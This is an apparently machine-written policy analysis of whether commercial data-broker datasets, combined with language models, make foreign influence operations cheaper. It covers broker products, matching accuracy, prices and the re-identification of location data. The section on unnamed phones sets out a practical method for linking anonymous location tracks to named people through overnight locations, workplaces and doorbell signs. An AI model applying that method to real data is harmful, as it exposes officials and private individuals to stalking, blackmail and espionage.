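# Commercial population datasets and AI-driven foreign influence

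## The claim that bought data makes foreign influence cheaper

A commercial population dataset covers a large share of a country's people, with one record for each person, household or device. Companies called data brokers compile these datasets and sell them, mostly for marketing. Since about 2020, American officials have warned that a foreign government could buy such a dataset and have an AI system use it to write a different political message for every person in it.

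The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the American government, made an early version of the claim in 2020. It expected that personal data on other countries' citizens, together with AI analysis, would let China automate the search for people abroad "to target with propaganda or censorship". A year later, in *Defending America in the AI Era*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory panel, predicted that AI-enabled campaigns would send "a million individualized messages" as well as one powerful message to a million people, as twentieth-century propaganda did. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule behind its Data Security Program, quotes the 2020 assessment among its reasons for limiting transfers of bulk personal data to six named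 countries and to those they control.

The claim is not limited to American audiences or Chinese buyers. Brokers also hold records on Europeans and others, and a Western government or a private firm could use them in the same way. Nor does the general claim depend on Cambridge Analytica in Britain or GoLaxy in China, the two companies that public debate tends to associate with it.

### Where the records come from

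California law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. The definition covers a company that buys receipts from fifty supermarkets and resells them, but not a supermarket that keeps its own customers' receipts. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) counted 522 brokers on the state's register.

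Much of the data that brokers sell comes from everyday records and activity. Acxiom, one of the large American brokers, draws on public records of births, marriages, divorces and changes of address, as well as website cookies and surveys, according to *Guarding Digital Privacy* (2025). Brokers also get location data from phones and browsing data from trackers inside apps and websites. The Joint Economic Committee Minority's *Opt-Out Obstacles* (2026), a report by Democratic staff in the US Congress, also lists purchases, social media activity, workouts logged in fitness apps and donations to causes. More data comes from real-time bidding, the automatic auction of advertising space, which sends information about the person looking at a page to many bidders at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, studied nine brokers and found that they worked largely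 without consumers' knowledge (FTC, 2014).

Brokers also use the data they have collected to infer traits that nobody recorded, such as an illness in the family or a political leaning. They then sell advertisers lists of people who share a trait, called audience segments. The most useful data for politics in the United States is the voter file. States keep lists of who has registered and which elections each person voted in (never whom they voted for), and commercial vendors clean these lists and add other data to them.

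### From a record to a reachable person

Sending a message to a voter's phone takes more than the name and street address on a voter file. It also requires identity resolution, which matches records from two files using a detail they share.

Carol Novak is an invented voter in Erie, Pennsylvania. The voter file has her name and address. A shop where she holds a loyalty card has her name, address and email. A weather app has her email and her phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same device across apps. A broker with all three files can join the first two by name and address and the last two by email, which links Carol's voting record to her phone. Apps produce such links all the time. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) describes how one download can send the identifier to several trackers together with the user's location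 and email address. Companies often exchange emails in hashed form, meaning each side converts the address into a scrambled code. The same address always gives the same code, so the join still works.

LiveRamp is the best-known firm in this trade. One of its systems links names, postal addresses, emails and phone numbers, and a second connects those records to phones, browsers and connected televisions. The research institute Cracked Labs found that LiveRamp keeps identity records on 700 million people worldwide, including 45 million in the United Kingdom and 25 million in France. LiveRamp's *RampID Explained* describes the resulting identifier as representing an "individual or household", which is a problem because a household identifier can cover several people.

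Konitzer and Rothschild (2026), in *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, examined matches that a survey company had bought in 2019 and 2020. Vendors usually advertise their match rate, the share of records for which they return anything. LiveRamp returned advertising identifiers for 65% of the voter records it received, with an average of 3.4 identifiers per matched record in the five states examined. Kochava, which matched phones to voters, attached an average of 7.9 voters to each matched phone. To measure how often a link led to the right person, Konitzer and Rothschild compared the age bracket and gender on the voter file with what the phone's owner had reported in a survey, then corrected for chance agreement. They estimated that the link was correct for about 13% of LiveRamp links and 15% of the Kochava links that the vendor had labelled as individual. The LiveRamp estimate rests on only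 119 links, and both products are old.

In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users, and the supply of iPhone identifiers collapsed. *‘Cookie-less’ identification for/against privacy?* traces how advertisers have come to rely more on the emails, names and phone numbers that companies collect from their own customers. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* against the data broker Kochava alleges that in many cases the company supplied precise phone locations already linked to names, addresses, emails and phone numbers, which would have spared buyers from matching the records themselves.

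### Selection and tailoring

An influence operation is an organised attempt, covert or declared, to change what a public believes or does for a political end. Some authors use narrower definitions, such as the one Hanhijärvi (2026) adopts in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, which requires a coordinated campaign, false or consciously distorted information, and a political intention to cause harm. The broader definition also covers true statements from a sender who is openly identified. It suits a question about data because a file on voters is equally useful for honest and dishonest persuasion.

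An operator, meaning whoever runs such an operation, can use personal data for selection or tailoring. Selection is choosing whom to reach. Tailoring is changing what a message says based on data about its recipient. Carol's finished record shows the difference.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Name, age, address | Carol Novak, 61, Erie, Pennsylvania | Voter file |
| Turnout | Voted in 2020 and 2024, not in 2022 | Voter file |
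| Email | Hashed address | Shop's loyalty card |
| Advertising identifier | Code for one Android phone | Weather app |
| Audience segment | "Cares for an elderly parent" | Broker's inference |

Suppose a foreign operator wants to turn Americans against military aid to an ally. It could use selection alone, filtering the file for Pennsylvanians who vote irregularly and look after a parent, and sending them all the same sentence about keeping the money at home. Or it could use tailoring alone, writing to every adult in the state but varying the text, so that Carol reads about the hours of home care the money would buy while her neighbour, a veteran, reads about shortages in the army. Most descriptions of the threat assume that the operator does both.

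Wrong data also affects selection and tailoring differently. If the broker guessed wrong and Carol's parents died years ago, a sender who used the data only to select her has wasted one message, while a sender who tailored the message to her has sent something odd, perhaps hurtful, that may expose the sender.

### What language models changed

Computers have long made it cheap to select people from a list, but tailoring messages to them used to require writers. At three minutes each, a million short messages take 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years, so campaigns wrote a few versions for a few segments. Covert operations had the same problem. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that troll farms, offices where paid staff run fake accounts, needed sustained spending on salaries, infrastructure and oversight.

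A language model, an AI system that produces text and can hold a conversation, drafts the same short message in seconds for a fraction of a cent, and the cost per message does not rise with volume. The operator does not need a large AI company to supply the model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) examines small models that run on ordinary hardware, and argues that they put strong propaganda capabilities within reach of small organisations and even individuals. Hanhijärvi finds that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI tools since at least 2022, and that the tools make content cheaper, more plentiful and more personal.

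Lawful American campaigns now also use the models to reply to voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once. Marty Santalucia, a partner at one of the firms that sell the service, told NPR that his firm had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. A human still writes the first text in almost all cases, and the model takes over when the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns were texting voters this way by the end of October. Santalucia's figures suggest that "a million individualized messages" would lead to far fewer than a million conversations, because most people who get a text never answer it, and the sender pays for delivery either way.

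### Two meanings of "targeting"

In official writing about data brokers, "targeting" can mean choosing an audience for a message or locating a person in order to watch, blackmail or attack them, and often both meanings appear in one sentence. An intelligence assessment of April 2020, which the Department of Justice has cited in support of its policy, warned that adversaries were learning to "target and influence, or coerce" people in the United States and allied countries. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, lists Americans who might be swayed by influence operations alongside those open to blackmail or recruitment.

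Testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Threats and Challenges Posed to DoD Personnel and Operations* (2026) mostly concerns the second meaning. Joseph Kirschbaum of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explained how scattered online traces reveal a soldier's "pattern of life", meaning where they routinely go and when. *Mind the Gap* (2024) goes further, connecting commercial personal data to the target lists of automated weapons.

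Someone hunting one general needs that general's record to be accurate and recent, and can tolerate errors in all the others, whereas someone trying to persuade a public needs a modest average effect across very many people. A case in which journalists tracked officers with bought location data is therefore good evidence of a danger to officers, but almost no evidence about whether the same data would help change people's minds. Equally, a government may have ample reason to restrict sales to protect its soldiers even if personalised propaganda turns out to be weak.

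### The claim in six premises

The claim about influence, with the policy that officials attach to it, needs all of the following.

1. A foreign operator can obtain the data.
2. The data are accurate and lead to a reachable person.
3. AI can turn the data into tailored messages cheaply.
4. Tailored messages persuade more than good untailored ones.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of the data and of delivery.
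6. No substitute, meaning another source of data, would serve the operator about as well.

A foreign operator might buy a population dataset in its own name, through a front company or from a reseller. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, uses California's data broker register to list 33 brokers that reported selling or sharing data in 2025 with buyers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Seven of them later told EPIC that their entries were wrong. The register does not show which data the brokers provided or how much. It also counts any company based in one of the four countries as a "foreign actor", so it does not distinguish a company's marketing department from a government ministry.

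The second premise has two parts, and either can be true without the other. A correct profile may come with a dead phone number, and a working number may belong to Carol's husband. The word "good" matters in the fourth premise because a language model that can write a million tailored messages can also help write one excellent message for everybody, and the tailored messages have to outperform that one.

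The fifth premise concerns the cost per persuaded person, meaning total spending divided by the number of people whose view or vote changes because of it. In an invented example, an operator can already reach a million people at three cents each, so it spends $30,000. An untailored message persuades 1,000 of them, at $30 each. With a bought file costing $3,000, tailored messages persuade 1,200, and the cost falls to $27.50 each. If the file cost more than $6,000, the operator would do better without it. An operator that uses the file only to choose whom to reach can skip the third and fourth premises, but the fifth still applies. Its gain then has to come from not paying to reach people who were never going to change their minds.

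### Why a restriction needs the sixth premise

If the first five premises are true, the bought file is worth having, but it does not follow that taking it away would hurt the operator. Suppose the operator in the example could get equally good data elsewhere for $3,600. A ban that stopped the purchase would raise the operator's cost per persuaded person from $27.50 to $28. If there were no other source, the cost would go back to $30. In general, the burden of a restriction is the operator's cost under its next-best option minus its cost with the bought file. The next-best option may be a substitute or no personal data at all.

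Foreign operators that can't buy data have other ways to get it. Thieves took records on 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit agency that is also a broker, in 2017, and on an estimated 270 million from the broker National Public Data in 2023, according to the Joint Economic Committee Minority. A chatbot can also ask people what they care about, as some campaign bots already do. But stolen and bought data may be more useful together. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected adversaries to combine commercial data with stolen files such as the personnel records taken from the US government in 2015. Losing access to bought data would hurt an operator more if it needed that data to make sense of stolen files.

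Defenders of restriction can argue for it without claiming that it would cut off supply. One expert in Governing's *What Are the Risks if Foreign Adversaries Obtain U.S. Data?* thought that the United States probably cannot stop all data gathering by its adversaries but can make it harder and more resource-intensive. This aim makes the sixth premise a matter of degree. In the example, a ban is worth 50 cents per persuaded person if the substitute costs $3,600, and $2 if it costs $5,400.

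## What brokers sell, at what price and how accurately

The operator in the previous section's example paid $3,000 for data on a million people. What a real operator would get depends on the product. Some products give the buyer names and addresses to write to, while others only let the buyer pay to show advertisements to people whose names it never learns.

### The main products

Consumer marketing files come closest to the population dataset that officials worry about. Acxiom says it has profiles of roughly 95% of American adults, and its competitor Epsilon claims to cover "virtually every marketable U.S. household", according to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026). The advocacy group Consumer Reports asked volunteers to request their own files under new laws in several states. More than 100 files had come back by September 2026, when The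 Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026) described them. Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit in Oregon, received 58 pages from Acxiom about her income, education, shopping and charitable giving, including the coordinates of her home. Across the files, Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories, many scored out of 100, including how likely people were to give to charity, have trouble affording food, or be looking to buy a Tesla Cybertruck.

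Brokers can hold a person's postal address, phone advertising identifier, home internet address and television's tracking code, so a buyer might reach the person by letter or on a screen. Clients don't receive everything the broker holds. Acxiom says the marketing products it licenses exclude detailed financial information and the specifics of purchases. These omissions matter little to a propagandist, because it is easier to filter a million people by a charity score than by their receipts.

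American voter files contain fewer kinds of data, but the data is more reliable. In about thirty states, they include the voter's registered party along with their name, address and turnout history. In other states, commercial vendors estimate party from other data. A buyer can write to the address or pay a company such as LiveRamp to match the voter to a phone. Some files are free, such as North Carolina's, which anyone can download from the state elections board.

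People-search sites gather public records and charge customers to search them. A typical result lists a person's current and past addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Customers usually look up one name at a time, so the sites are better suited to tracking down an individual than to influencing a population, although they can supply phone numbers missing from another dataset.

A location history is a list of coordinates and times attached to a phone's advertising identifier. The phone's overnight location is usually its owner's home, although brokers often call these histories anonymous because they contain a device code and no name. A buyer can send an advertisement to the device or look up the address.

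The buyer of an audience segment picks a label such as "interested in travel" on an advertising platform, and the platform shows its ad to devices that carry the label. The buyer never receives a list. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, put the surcharge for the broker's data at $1.33 per thousand ads. An operator can use a segment to select an audience, but can tailor the message only to the group. It could write one text for people who care for a parent, but not one for Carol Novak, the invented voter in Erie. The platform handles the ad and the payment, which gives it a chance to refuse a foreign political customer.

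### How advertising auctions leak data

Suppose Carol opens her weather app. Before an ad appears, software in the app sends an advertising exchange a description of the ad space and of the person looking at it, which can include the app's name, the phone's advertising identifier, a location and the time. The exchange passes this description to many companies, and each decides within a fraction of a second how much to bid. The highest bidder shows Carol its ad. The losing bidders get the same description for free, so a company that stores these descriptions can build a record of her phone without ever winning an auction.

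IAPP's *ICCL report details scale of real-time bidding industry* cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) that real-time bidding exposes an average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and an average European's 376 times. The ICCL is a rights group that has campaigned against the practice for years. After the data is broadcast, there is "no way to know or limit" what the recipients do with it, according to an ICCL passage quoted in MediaPost's *Privacy Watchdog Issues New Warnings About Real-Time Bidding*.

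ICCL's *America's hidden security crisis* (2023) draws on tens of thousands of pages of bidding data. It reports that Google and other firms send data about people in the United States to companies in Russia and China, where national laws let security agencies demand access. It adds that a foreign state can also get the data indirectly, from any of the many recipients inside the United States. ICCL documented that data reaches these countries, which is weaker evidence than a case of an agency using it. But this matters for the first premise, that a foreign operator can obtain the data, because no broker has to agree to a sale.

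The same investigation found segments describing people's financial problems and mental health, including one for likely survivors of sexual abuse. Justin Sherman, who studies data brokers, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee further examples from 2023, such as "People who work in the Pentagon". A segment's name is evidence that somebody offers it, but not that the people in it fit the description, and for most segments nobody outside the trade has checked whether they do.

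### Buying records on American service members

*Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Duke University contacted 12 American brokers from a newly registered .org domain and asked for data on service members. Three brokers sold to them. The team then approached the same three from a .asia domain, using an internet address in Singapore, and all three sold again. In total, the team bought eight datasets containing about 50,000 records for a little over $10,000.

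| Seller | Buyer's domain | Records | Details beyond name, postal address and email | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker 3 | .org | 5,000 | Branch of service | 20 cents |
| Broker 3 | .org | 5,000 friends and relatives | None | 20 cents |
| Broker 3 | .org | 15,000 | 15 health conditions | About 22 cents |
| Broker 4 | .org | 5,000 | Mobile number | 12.5 cents |
| Broker 6 | .org | 4,951 | Political affiliation, religion, income, credit rating and others | 21.3 cents |
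| Broker 3 | .asia | 5,000 | Mobile number | 32 cents |
| Broker 4 | .asia | 5,000 | Mobile number, age, marital status, interest in politics and others | 12 cents |
| Broker 6 | .asia | 5,048 | Religion, ethnicity, credit rating, children's ages and others | 25 cents |

Brokers vetted buyers unevenly. Broker 4 wanted to verify the buyers' identity by phone, then offered to skip this if they paid by wire transfer. Broker 3 asked for a sample of the mail that the buyers planned to send, but sold anyway when they said they would not contact anyone. Two other brokers balked, one because it dealt only with verified companies and one because it doubted that a legitimate organisation was behind the request. A location broker said it would not supply data around military bases.

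The .asia domain made little difference. Broker 4's salesperson complained that the company could not vet the customer, but still sold the data, withholding only the income and credit fields. Later the broker asked why the team did not "just take 100k" records at once.

Sherman told The Record that the result is "kind of the floor" for a foreign government, because his team had to avoid deception and Russian intelligence doesn't. The team's .asia website disclosed the connection with Duke. However, the wire payments were also marked as coming through Duke, which may have reassured a seller that checked. Singapore is not one of the six countries named in the Data Security Program, and the federal rules on such sales came after the purchases. The experiment shows that a vague customer with an Asian web domain could buy thousands of named records. An order for every adult in the country might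 raise questions that an order for 5,000 did not.

*Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) provides more recent evidence on vetting, from the trade in leads, which are records of people who have asked online for something like an insurance quote. The researchers planted test profiles, registered as a buyer, and used postcode-radius targeting to try to reach their own profiles. They also bought 304 leads from two other sellers. Only one vendor they approached questioned a request for people with particular health conditions, and it asked them to self-certify that they would use the leads for marketing.

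### What a whole population would cost

One broker that the Duke team did not buy from gave an itemised quote. Names, emails and phone numbers of service members around Washington would cost about 21 cents per person. Age, gender or a record of political donations would add half a cent, income or net worth one cent, and occupation or credit rating a cent and a half. All twelve traits on offer would add nine cents. This broker would therefore have charged more than twice as much for contact details as for the twelve traits, which a language model would use to tailor a message.

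Larger orders cost less per record. Another broker quoted five cents for a record with an email address, or eight cents for one with both an email address and a mobile number. Sherman and colleagues saw advertised prices as low as one cent for very large purchases. The United States has about 260 million adults, so a file on all of them would cost $2.6 million at one cent each and $31 million at 12 cents. These are rough bounds, because a buyer on that scale would negotiate, but a government could afford either.

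It is less clear whether the file would pay for itself. In the previous section's example, the data stopped being worth buying at $6,000 per million people, or 0.6 cents a record, which is less than any price the Duke team paid or saw advertised. But that example assumed a single message. An operator that used the file for fifty messages could spread the price over all of them, at least until the records went out of date as people moved and changed phone numbers.

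### What brokers told California

EPIC identified 33 brokers in California's register that had declared foreign sales. The number is more alarming than the names, which include Moody's and PitchBook, sellers of financial information; CoStar, which covers commercial property; and Meltwater and Cision, which serve public relations departments. Such firms have ordinary corporate customers in China, and a sale to one such customer is enough for an entry.

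Epsilon is the entry most directly relevant to population data, because it holds a consumer marketing file on most American households. The Justice Department had earlier charged the company over knowingly selling data on elderly people to scammers. The register doesn't show whether Epsilon's foreign customers received household records or something else.

EPIC notes that 32 of the 33 brokers reported collecting personal information together with device identifiers, and five reported collecting precise locations. These register entries describe what a broker collects from Californians, which may differ from what it sold abroad. The register also does not list the recipients or their countries.

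Two of the seven brokers that disputed their entries, Irys and Media.net, had been among the five with precise locations. EPIC inferred that other brokers might have made the opposite mistake and failed to report foreign sales they had made.

Other parts of the register are no more reliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the number of privacy requests each broker reported to the state with the number on its website. Only 27 brokers, or 5.9%, reported the same number in both places. Tapad, an advertising company, listed over 29 million requests on its site and 2,537 in the register. The disclosures are good enough to justify an investigation, but not to estimate how much data on Californians has reached Chinese or Russian buyers.

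### Populations outside the United States

Brokers also cover many other countries, but less consistently. Acxiom claims to hold data on billions of people worldwide, and its website offers ways to opt out to residents of Germany, France, Italy, Austria, Switzerland and some other countries. It says that in certain countries it handles only anonymous or aggregated information. An operator could use aggregated data to choose which town or district to target, but not to contact individuals there.

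Few democracies let outsiders buy data as detailed as an American voter file. In Britain, anyone can buy the open electoral register, which lists the names and addresses of voters who have not opted out, but not their party or turnout history. A foreign operator targeting British voters would therefore depend more on inferences about their politics than one targeting Pennsylvanians.

Bidding data fills some of the gap, because auctions take place wherever apps and websites carry targeted advertising, including in Taiwan. ICCL's *Australia’s hidden security crisis* covers Australians whose data flows abroad this way, and a companion report, ICCL (2023), covers European officials and military personnel. The Australian report also describes Patternz, a private surveillance tool that uses bidding data to profile 5 billion people. Even if that figure is inflated, a company can apparently assemble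 records on foreign populations without buying a marketing file in each country.

### Recorded facts and guesses

The second premise, that the data are accurate and lead to a reachable person, looks stronger for facts that somebody recorded than for traits that a broker inferred. An address or a party registration can go out of date, but an official or a shop recorded it at some point. Brokers compute traits such as Carol's "alcohol usage" or her chance of buying a Cybertruck from purchases, neighbourhood and the behaviour of people who seem similar.

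Buyers can't always tell whether a listed political affiliation is an official record or an estimate. Broker 6 sold the Duke team a column of political affiliations for service members in Washington, Maryland and Virginia. Maryland registers voters by party but Virginia does not, so the column probably mixed official records with estimates.

The best-known test of inferred traits dates back to late 2016. Neumann and colleagues took leading brokers' segments of web users in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and compared the labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves.

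| Segment | Share of people with the trait in the segment | Share in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The average broker identified gender less accurately than random guessing would. Shared computers explain part of this, since accuracy was 51.4% in homes without children and 37.2% in homes with them. The choice of benchmark may explain more. Neumann and colleagues compared the segments with the general population, so if their panel had more women than men, the brokers did not do as badly as it appears. The interest segments were more accurate, but they were also easier to get right, because a person counted as interested in sport if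 they played, watched or wanted to read about any sport.

Accuracy varied widely among brokers, from 25.7% male in the worst broker's "male" segment to 62.7% in the best one's. Customers had little way to tell which broker was more accurate before they paid.

In a separate test, the same researchers asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ads to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms chose their own data and websites, and 59% of the ads reached the right group, more than double the 26.5% expected by chance. A thousand banner ads cost $4.20 with targeting and $1.67 without, so a thousand ads that reached the intended men cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without. Targeting saved money on video ads because the space itself is expensive. A thousand video ads that reached the intended men cost about $32 with targeting and $45 without.

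*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), a later study by Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier research, ran five field tests on 15 brokers. It linked gaps in coverage and accuracy to people's socio-economic status, with poorer people harder to profile. An operator that wanted to reach the poorest voters would therefore be buying the brokers' least complete and least accurate data. Neumann and Tucker's *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective* examined one occupational group, people who buy technology for their employers. It found that targeting by the subject of the web page, or by demographic data that publishers had collected themselves, worked better than the brokers' segments.

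Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. Reed said that much of her Acxiom file was incorrect, and one of the volunteers' reports contained six different guesses at the same person's age. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher requested their own data and received information from 22 brokers. Four brokers supplied vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or Spanish-speaking. This evidence covers only people who requested their files and brokers that provided them. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a third of brokers failed to fulfil such requests, and nobody outside those firms knows how accurate their records are.

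A language model might make better guesses than the brokers. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a prototype that uses AI to infer traits from the data on a phone. Users rated 48.8% of its inferences completely accurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. The paper compares the first number with the 24.4% in the table above, but the comparison is loose because people readily accept a vague description of their habits, while a label like "man between 25 and 54" is either right or wrong. The result suggests that an operator with raw data could ignore the broker's labels and produce its own, but it would need data as rich as a phone's contents, which a marketing file doesn't provide.

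None of these audits tested the traits that matter most in accounts of AI propaganda, such as personality or readiness to change one's mind about military aid. Brokers sell guesses at political leaning, which an auditor could check against a survey. But to find out whether someone is persuadable, an auditor would have to show similar people a message and measure whether their opinions change.

### Whether the message reaches the right person

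An accurate profile is of little use if it is linked to the wrong person's phone. Konitzer and Rothschild audited voter-to-phone links by checking whether age bracket and gender agreed. Correct links should always agree on both, while wrong links will agree about 10% of the time because there are ten possible combinations. If *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *b* the rate among wrong links, the share of correct links is (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). Kochava's individual matches agreed 23.6% of the time, so the estimated share of correct links is (0.236 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 15%. Allowing for mistakes in the voter file or the survey raises the estimate only to 17%.

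Kochava's confidence ratings did little to identify the correct links. By the same calculation, links with its highest rating led to the right person about 10% of the time. Comparing states of residence helped more. When the LiveRamp phone's owner reported living in the same state as the linked voter, age and gender agreed in 41% of cases, compared with 7.4% when the states differed. By the formula, 41% agreement implies that about a third of the same-state links were correct. This rests on about fifty links, and Konitzer and Rothschild present the split only as a description, but a careful buyer with access to the phones' locations could presumably discard many of the bad links.

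Errors in the profile and errors in the link compound. Suppose that 30% of voters care for an elderly parent, that 60% of the people in a broker's segment of carers are carers, and that 15% of the links lead to the intended person. Of every 100 messages, 85 then go to other people, about 26 of whom happen to be carers, and the 15 correct links reach nine more. About 35% of the audience are therefore carers, compared with 30% of a random audience and 60% if every link were correct. The other 65% get a message that doesn't apply to them.

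An operator can avoid the device link by emailing or texting people straight from a marketing file. When Sherman and colleagues asked Broker 3 how reliable its records were, the broker promised at least 90% accuracy and said it ran the email addresses through commercial verification services. It did not seem to verify names or traits similarly. Those services can confirm that an address accepts mail, but not that the person named in the record reads it.

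## What bought data has done in surveillance and targeting

Konitzer and Rothschild found that vendors often linked a voter to the wrong phone. A buyer with a phone's location history can usually work out who carries it without a vendor's link. Several governments buy such histories, and reporters have used free samples to find the homes of European officials. These cases are the best evidence that commercial data gives a state real power over people, including people in other countries.

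### How an unnamed phone leads to a name

Suppose a location file covering Brussels contains millions of records, 400 of them from one phone. The buyer sorts the file by advertising identifier, which groups those 400 records into a single track. If 90 of them fall between midnight and five in the morning, when most people sleep, and nearly all of those are at one house, the phone's owner almost certainly lives there. Records from weekday mornings and afternoons reveal the workplace in the same way.

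The house narrows the search to a household, and the workplace usually singles out one member of it. Say three adults live there, and one in 500 of the city's adults works in the office where the phone spends its days. If jobs were spread at random, the chance that either of the other two adults also worked there would be about 2 in 500, or 0.4%. (Couples often meet at work, so the true chance is higher.)

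The buyer still needs a name for the track. *Targeting the EU*, an investigation by the German news site netzpolitik.org and media partners in four countries, explains that the doorbell sign of a detached house often supplies one, and that a telephone directory or a resident's own website can do the same. Residents of flats are harder to identify because coordinates rarely distinguish between floors, so the buyer may have to compare the building's residents with a staff list. Once the buyer has a name, the remaining points show that person's movements, such as visits to a clinic, a trade union office or a brothel.

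A buyer can also start from a place, list every phone that appeared there, and trace each one to its owner's home. Someone who knows none of the employees at a military base could find some of them this way.

Neither approach works for every phone. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, explains that when brokers lack a phone's exact position, they estimate it from its internet address, which gives only the city. Apple's tracking rules have also reduced the supply of location data, so data collectors concentrate on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation and dating apps.

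### The Databroker Files

In 2024 netzpolitik.org and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk began publishing a series called the Databroker Files. A US broker they had reached through a Berlin data marketplace gave them 3.6 billion location points from Germany. The reporters used the data to identify senior government officials and military and intelligence personnel. With the American magazine Wired, they also traced people with access to NATO and US military sites, according to heise online's *Media research*.

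The broker charged nothing for the German data, which makes the case stronger evidence than a sale would be of how easily a foreign buyer could get the data. Some later accounts mistakenly describe the transfer as a purchase. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the German think tank interface, does so when it discusses a US Justice Department memorandum on the case.

The reporters then used two more free samples, which brokers hand out to advertise paid subscriptions, to look at Brussels. heise online's *Espionage via Online Gray Market* reported that the newest sample dated from July 2025.

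| | Germany | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Location points | 3.6 billion | About 278 million |
| Device identifiers | About 11 million | 2.6 million |
| Average points per identifier | About 330 | About 107 |
| Price | Free | Free |

The Belgian samples contained data from 264 devices at the European Commission's headquarters, 756 at the European Parliament and 543 at NATO. Some of these must have belonged to visitors, especially at the Parliament, and the tracks at the Commission averaged fewer than eight location points inside the building. The reporters still found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the people they identified confirmed that the data showed their home, their workplace and their movements around the city.

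Five addresses is a small yield from more than 1,500 devices, although the reporters did not say how many tracks they tried to identify. Coverage was also uneven. A digital rights campaigner who volunteered her advertising identifier appeared in the data once, while a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo appeared often enough to reveal his home and where he had been on holiday. The reporters say brokers sometimes pad their files with fake identifiers, so the true number of phones may be below 2.6 million.

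The institutions took the danger seriously. The Commission gave its staff new guidance on their phones' tracking settings, and a NATO representative urged the reporters not to link any phone at its headquarters to a named person.

### What the American intelligence panel concluded

Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, had already asked a panel of outside advisers how the country's 18 intelligence agencies should handle commercially available information. The panel's report is dated January 2022 and was declassified in June 2023, according to *Commercially Available Information*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

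ODNI (2022) covers only data that the general public can buy, not stolen files or products sold solely to governments, so a foreign intelligence service could in principle have bought anything it describes. The panel had "no doubt" that such data had significant intelligence value for both the United States and its adversaries. It also found that the agencies' rules were outdated because they treated a purchased location history as public information, like a newspaper, although it revealed things that a government could once have learned only through targeted surveillance.

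The panel illustrated re-identification with a 2019 New York Times investigation. The newspaper obtained more than 50 billion location points from over 12 million American phones and used public information to start matching them to names within minutes. It tracked President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail. The panel warned that an agency could use similar data to identify everyone who attended a protest, and that commercial data in the wrong hands could make blackmail and stalking easier.

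It recommended that the agencies first catalogue the data they bought, then set standards for buying and using it, and then write more precise rules for sensitive data. Earlier attempts to trace purchases through procurement records had failed.

The two unclassified examples of the data's value that the agencies wrote for the panel were rather tame. One concerned internet domains used by hackers, and the other concerned population movements after natural disasters. In a third case, more relevant to tracking people, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was funding another agency's purchases of phone locations from around the world. The DIA kept the American records in a separate database and, on five occasions in two and a half years, had given its staff permission to search them.

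The report contains little about influence. It quotes a suggestion from Duke University that foreign actors could use brokers' data to strengthen their campaigns in American elections, but the panel cautions that it had "not necessarily validated these examples" with the agencies. Officials can therefore cite the panel as strong support for the claim that bought data helps spies, but not that it helps propagandists.

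### Which governments buy

The public learned considerably more about government purchases of commercial data in 2026, when Citizen Lab investigated Webloc, a system that the Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed and the American company Penlink now sells. Documents about the product describe constantly updated records from up to 500 million mobile devices, with searches reaching back up to three years. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, the first confirmed use of such a system in Europe. El Salvador's national police bought it in 2021. American customers include the military, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and some local police departments.

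Other European states also use intelligence from advertising data, known as ADINT. heise online's *Advertising tracking* reported that at least two German state criminal police offices had bought data from brokers without a clear legal basis. According to the think tank interface, Norway's intelligence oversight committee concluded that the country's foreign intelligence service had bought metadata unlawfully under the rules then in force. The think tank also surveyed people who oversee intelligence agencies in eleven democracies. Only one delegation said it was told when an agency signed a new contract for data, and none could block such a contract.

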